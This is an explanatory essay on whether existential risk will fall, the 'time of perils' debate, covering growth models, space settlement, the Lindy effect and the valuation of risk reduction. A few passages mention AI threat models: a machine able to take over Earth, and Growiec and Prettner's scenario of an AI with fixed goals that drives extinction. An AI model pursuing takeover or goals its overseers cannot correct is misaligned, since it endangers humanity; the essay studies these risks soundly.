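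Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from economics, and a present hazard of about 0.1% a year. In the simulation, the hazard peaks at a little under 0.2% about 25 years from now and eventually falls by about a third each century. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe caused by its own technology. The planner discounts future wellbeing at 2% a year, so the result doesn't depend on unusual concern for distant generations. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose k, α and β partly to produce a present hazard of 0.1% and a peak in about 25 years, so the simulation isn't independent evidence for either.

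The model also implies that faster growth can make humanity safer, because it shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of technology. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. This result applies to state risks. If each new technology instead brings a fixed transition risk and policy doesn't respond, developing the technology sooner doesn't change the chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), a newer version under the same title, concludes in its abstract that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive if some dangerous technology already exists.

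In these models, society does most of its spending on safety after it has become rich. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds the opposite timing in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its systems and making them safer. The company should do safety research early relative to serving customers, because what researchers learn early protects people for more of the dangerous period. Gan assumes that the danger ends once AI development reaches a fixed endpoint, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner has to keep spending on safety forever.

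### The dispute over the growth model

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument among the best for a time of perils, but he doubts that it describes the main risks. In the 2019 version, consumption raises the hazard. That fits climate change, but most pessimists worry more about AI and engineered pandemics, where the danger comes from technology. Thorstad argues that one can't just replace consumption with technology and expect the same result, because technology also affects how much safety a society can produce.

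He also questions whether more spending on safety reliably reduces risk. Protecting Earth from a large asteroid would require a way to deflect it, but people could use the same method to direct an asteroid towards Earth. Ord and other pessimists think developing this technology could increase the total risk.

Thorstad's other objection is that societies don't spend the optimal amount on safety. Every country benefits when one of them reduces extinction risk, so each would prefer the others to pay. Many of the benefits go to people who aren't yet born, so politicians who face elections every few years have less reason to spend money on safety. Pessimists themselves often complain that governments spend far too little on preventing extinction.

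In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, Carl Shulman argued that a country that fears conquest may keep spending on dangerous weapons however rich it becomes. Growth alone then wouldn't produce the shift to safety, and countries would first have to reduce the threat they pose to one another.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply to Thorstad in a footnote to the 2024 version, saying they believe the new model is robust to his criticism. Technology now raises the hazard directly, which answers his objection about the source of the risk. The asteroid problem remains, because their formula assumes that giving up consumption always makes humanity safer.

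They largely concede the point about policy, writing in their conclusion that faster growth may reduce risk less, or even increase it, if policy isn't optimal. They argue that growth still helps if governments *eventually* balance consumption against safety, and that only a severe and lasting failure of policy would reverse this. In the model, then, a rich society has a reason to reduce the hazard, but the prediction that it will do so still depends on how governments behave.

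Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, start from a hazard formula like Aschenbrenner's, in which consumption raises the risk and spending on safety lowers it. In one of their scenarios, an AI system runs the economy with goals that became fixed before anyone realised that growth was dangerous. The system spends nothing on safety, so the hazard rises with consumption and extinction is eventually certain. If the system could still correct its goals, Growiec and Prettner would expect it to respond to the danger and the hazard to fall again, as in Aschenbrenner's model.

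Growiec and Prettner also try two gentler assumptions about how growth affects the hazard. In one, the hazard rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises it by a fixed amount each year. In the other, the hazard can't rise above a ceiling. Extinction is still certain in both cases, and with a ceiling the hazard is again constant in the long run.

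## Judging whether the hazard will fall, and allowing for uncertainty

A 10% cut in this century's risk was worth 160v with a short time of perils, but only 0.1v with a permanent hazard of 20%. The 160v figure requires the hazard to fall 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%, within two centuries and then stay low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model is one argument that something like this could happen, and the other arguments are less formal.

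Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that the usual case for pessimism seems to be a reason to doubt that the hazard rate will fall. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology has given people unprecedented power to destroy. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. A pessimist who expects lasting safety has to explain how people will learn to manage what they invent.

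### Wisdom

Carl Sagan thought the underlying problem was that humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord agrees, and treats humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Bostrom is more guarded, and says only that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century.

Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would lower the risk so far. For example, he argues that unity would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to a country with 5% of the world's population, because a world union would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

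The unity calculation measures how much more a government would care about extinction, not how far the risk would fall. Countries that stopped fearing one another might give up an arms race altogether, but nobody has shown that unity would reduce the risk 2,000-fold. If the risk fell twentyfold, to 1%, the 10% cut would be worth only 1.6v.

### Space settlement

Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation must settle space, because a disaster on one planet would then leave people alive on others. Thorstad accepts this reasoning for asteroids and supervolcanoes. However, natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate, most of which comes from AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over Earth. Settlements light years apart would have years to prepare for a threat from elsewhere, but he expects them to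 take many millennia to build.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of space but shares the worry behind it. He suspects that humanity won't last in the long run without "a real game-changer", because dealing with one risk leaves the others in place.

Readers of an early online version of Thorstad's argument thought he underrated the protection that even nearby colonies would offer. They argued that a Martian settlement would have airlocks and close monitoring, and would probably hear about a pandemic on Earth before the disease arrived. Thorstad answered that pessimists have in mind a worse case, where someone infects every living person with a dormant virus before activating it. Settlement therefore seems to offer more protection against accidents than against a deliberate attack or a hostile AI.

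A delay before the hazard falls is the weaker objection, because the 10% cut would still be worth about 27v even if the hazard fell to 0.01% only after ten centuries. The stronger objection is that a danger able to reach every settlement would keep the hazard high no matter how many settlements there were.

### A limited number of dangerous technologies

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where the risk continues because people keep drawing. But there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, in which case a civilisation that has survived them all would face no new ones.

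If humanity ran out of dangerous technologies to invent, it would face no more transition risks, but state risks would remain because it would still have to live with the technologies it already had. Inventing the remaining ones could also be deadly. If ten remain and each has a 20% chance of causing extinction, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving them all, however slowly it invents them.

There is also little evidence of how close the hazard rate is to its lowest point. Tarsney observes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that most of the dangers that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago. Even a convincing argument that each known danger will fade is therefore weak evidence that the total risk will fall. He adds that risk appears to have risen since the start of the twentieth century, which is some evidence that it will rise further. He still considers a time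 of perils plausible, though highly speculative.

### Advanced AI

In reply to Thorstad, Carl Shulman argued that the hazard will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. He argued that cheap detection and sterilisation could stop pandemics, and that local production could let an economy regrow after a disaster. His strongest reason is that AI systems that reliably do what people intend could block threats from systems that don't, and could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach such a state.

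This mechanism could produce both the speed and the permanence that Thorstad asks for. He sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one article. His conclusion that the time of perils is poorly supported therefore covers wisdom, economic growth and space settlement, but not the mechanism many pessimists rely on most. He said in the online discussion that if the other arguments fail, it becomes more important to get this one right.

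The argument has weaknesses. AI is the largest single risk in Ord's estimate for this century. An AI that doesn't destroy humanity at once might still fail to keep good values for millions of years, or to cooperate with the AI systems of distant colonies.

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi make a related argument about "lock-in", when some arrangement of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. They think this could happen when artificial general intelligence arrives, perhaps followed by a permanent world government. Lock-in would explain how a low hazard could last, but a locked-in arrangement need not be safe or good. In one of their examples, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction this century but makes every future century 5% less valuable, so it does more harm than good. It would be worthwhile if the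 risk it removed were 20%.

Nobody knows how soon such AI might arrive. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will begin to transform the world. The date could determine how long the dangerous period lasts. If AI brought the hazard down to 0.01% by the end of this century, a 10% cut in a 20% risk would be worth about 200v.

### Survival as evidence of low risk

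A separate objection to the constant hazard model applies even if the hazard never falls. Shulman points out that a hazard of 50% per century implies a chance of about 10^-3000 of surviving a million years. He calls this absurd because it depends on treating a guess about the hazard as a certainty. Someone who gives even 1% credence to a constant hazard of 0.01% per century should put the chance of surviving that long at about 0.4%, almost all of which comes from their 1% credence in the lower hazard.

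Suppose someone thinks the hazard is constant and equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% per century. The average hazard this century is then 10%. If the hazard were 20%, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, so if it does survive that long, credence in the 20% hypothesis falls from 50% to about 10%, and the average hazard falls to about 2%. After fifty centuries the average is about 0.01%, even though the true hazard has stayed constant.

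The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. For example, a book in print for three hundred years seems likely to outlast one in print for three. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out the general theory and shows that uncertainty alone can produce the effect, though people often explain it by saying that such things grow more robust with age. A radioactive substance with an unknown half-life doesn't change over time, but each hour without a decay gives an observer more evidence that it decays slowly.

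The averaged hazard can fall even if the true hazard is rising, so a falling average is no evidence that the world will become safer. Ord proves that this fall can occur when the true hazard grows as any fixed power of time, if the observer is unsure of its scale. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, and it fades if the observer is certain that the hazard is above some positive minimum.

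The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that the same mathematics applies to discount rates. If the right rate is constant but unknown, the effective rate declines over time towards the lowest plausible one. If rates of 1% and 5% a year are equally likely, a benefit 200 years away keeps 6.8% of its value. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would leave 0.27%. Since a constant extinction hazard works like a discount rate, Ord suggests that economists should let the rate decline when they are unsure of the hazard.

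### Why the averaged hazard overstates the value of a rescue

The averaged survival curve is the right one for estimating the chance that humanity will exist in a thousand years, or for valuing a benefit that people will receive then if they exist. But it gives the wrong value for preventing extinction this century.

Suppose we give equal credence to hazards of 20% and 0.01%. Cutting this century's hazard by 10% is then worth 0.1v on average, because it is worth 0.1v in either case. If the hazard is 20%, the cut removes two percentage points of risk to a future worth 5v. If the hazard is 0.01%, the cut removes a thousandth of a percentage point of risk to a future worth 10,000v. Multiplying averages gives a much larger figure of about 56v, since the average hazard falls by one percentage point and people who survive this century can expect a future worth about 5,560v on average. That figure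 is too high because it combines the risk removed in the dangerous world with the long future of the safe one.

The error can be infinite. Suppose the hazard per century, r, is constant and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% (a uniform prior). The chance of surviving n centuries is the average of (1 − r)^n over all values of r, which is 1/(n + 1). If people remove all of this century's risk, only n − 1 of those centuries are risky, so the chance rises to 1/n. The gain for century n is 1/n − 1/(n + 1), and these gains add up to exactly one century.

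If someone treats the averaged curve as the true one, removing this century's average hazard of one half appears to double the chance of surviving to the end of each later century.

| Century | Chance of completing it | Chance if this century's risk is removed | Gain | Mistaken chance | Mistaken gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
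| 10 | 1/11 | 1/10 | 1/110 | 2/11 | 1/11 |
| Total over all centuries | | | 1 | | infinite |

A civilisation rescued from extinction has worse prospects, on average, than one that would have survived anyway, because civilisations that would have died this century are mostly in dangerous worlds. Under the uniform prior, the average hazard is two-thirds for rescued civilisations and one-third for those that needed no rescue.

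This result doesn't depend on the choice of prior. If the hazard is constant, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv whatever the hazard is, so it is worth fv when the hazard is unknown. Shulman's point about survival is correct, and it shows that the constant hazard model can greatly understate how long humanity may last. But uncertainty about a constant hazard doesn't raise the value of a one-century cut above v. The value can exceed v only if we have some credence that the hazard will fall.

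### Giving some credence to a fall

The safe procedure is to calculate the value of the action separately in each scenario, and then average the values. With 160v for a short time of perils and 0.1v for a permanent hazard of 20%, the results are:

| Credence in a short time of perils | Expected value of a 10% cut |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16v |
| 1% | 1.7v |
| 0.1% | 0.26v |
| 0 | 0.1v |

If someone's credence that the hazard will fall is above about one in 1,600, most of the cut's value comes from that possibility. They can therefore think Thorstad is probably right about the future and still value the cut at many times its value under a constant hazard.

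The post-peril risk is also uncertain, and its lowest plausible values affect the expected value of the cut most. If the risk were one in a billion per century instead of one in 10,000, the cut would be worth about 16 million v. A one-in-a-million credence in that scenario would add as much expected value as a 10% credence in the original one.

Thorstad accepted, in reply to a reader, that a one-in-a-million credence in a strong enough time of perils would often make risk reduction astronomically valuable. He gave several reasons why this doesn't settle the matter, including that small credences still reduce the estimate. A credence of one in 100,000 removes five zeros from it, and doubts about whether the future will be good, or about the moral theory behind the calculation, may remove more. He wanted to weaken the case for prioritising the far future step by step, without relying on one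 decisive objection.

How much this matters depends on the size of the original estimate. Dividing the 160v estimate by ten a few times would make it no larger than the constant hazard figure. But *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 people, and dividing that by ten billion still leaves 10^42.

Thorstad also stressed that the fall has to last, with no later return to today's level. He thought that, before hearing any argument for a lasting fall, people should give it very little credence, perhaps less than one in a billion. A risk that has recently risen would soon have to drop almost to nothing and stay there forever, and few quantities in nature behave like that.

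One reader objected that the risk must have been low for most of human history, so the present danger is the exception, and a return to low risk is not obviously stranger than a hazard that stays at 20%. Another answered that if such large jumps are rare, the simplest expectation is that the present level will continue. Such reasoning can support considering a fall less likely than the alternatives, but a probability of one in a billion is hard to defend once the specific mechanisms that could lower the risk are considered. It would require near-certainty that all of them fail, including the AI route that Thorstad's paper leaves open.

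### Tarsney's uncertain hazard

Tarsney applies uncertainty about the hazard to a donor's choice between two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which he estimates would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing existential risk, which he assumes would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by a fixed amount, p. To keep p deliberately low, he supposes that all of humanity's effort over that time could raise the chance by one percentage point and gives the donor a proportional share, which makes p about 2 × 10^-14.

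After the thousand years, "nullifying events" begin to erode the benefit at a constant rate r. These include later extinctions and the rise of another civilisation that would have filled humanity's place. The donation to reduce risk does more good than the health spending if r is below about 0.0135% a year when humanity spreads through space, or below about 0.0000012% a year when it stays on Earth.

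These thresholds assume that r is known. When Tarsney allows for uncertainty about r, the case for reducing existential risk becomes much stronger, because reducing it is worth so much more if r is small. In his model of space settlement, the donation is worth about a millionth as much as the health spending if r is 1% a year, and 47 million times as much if r is 0.0001%. A one-in-a-million credence in the lower rate would be enough to make the donation worth 47 times as much as the health spending.

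This doesn't contradict the cap of v, because p is an absolute change in the chance of surviving the next thousand years, while r applies only afterwards. Tarsney's r therefore corresponds to the later hazard in the model with two hazards. His averaging is sound if p doesn't depend on r.

That condition may fail, because a world with a low hazard later may also have a low hazard now. The donor would then have less risk to remove in the worlds where survival is worth most. If the hazard is otherwise constant, cutting it by a tenth this century raises the chance of lasting a thousand years by 0.27 percentage points when the hazard is 20% per century, but by only 0.001 points when it is 0.01%. Anyone who averages over r in Tarsney's model should therefore check whether p should vary with r.

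Tarsney has a different reservation about his result. On some plausible views of the world, the case for reducing existential risk depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains. He calls willingness to act on such probabilities "fanaticism" and leaves open whether a reasonable person should accept it.
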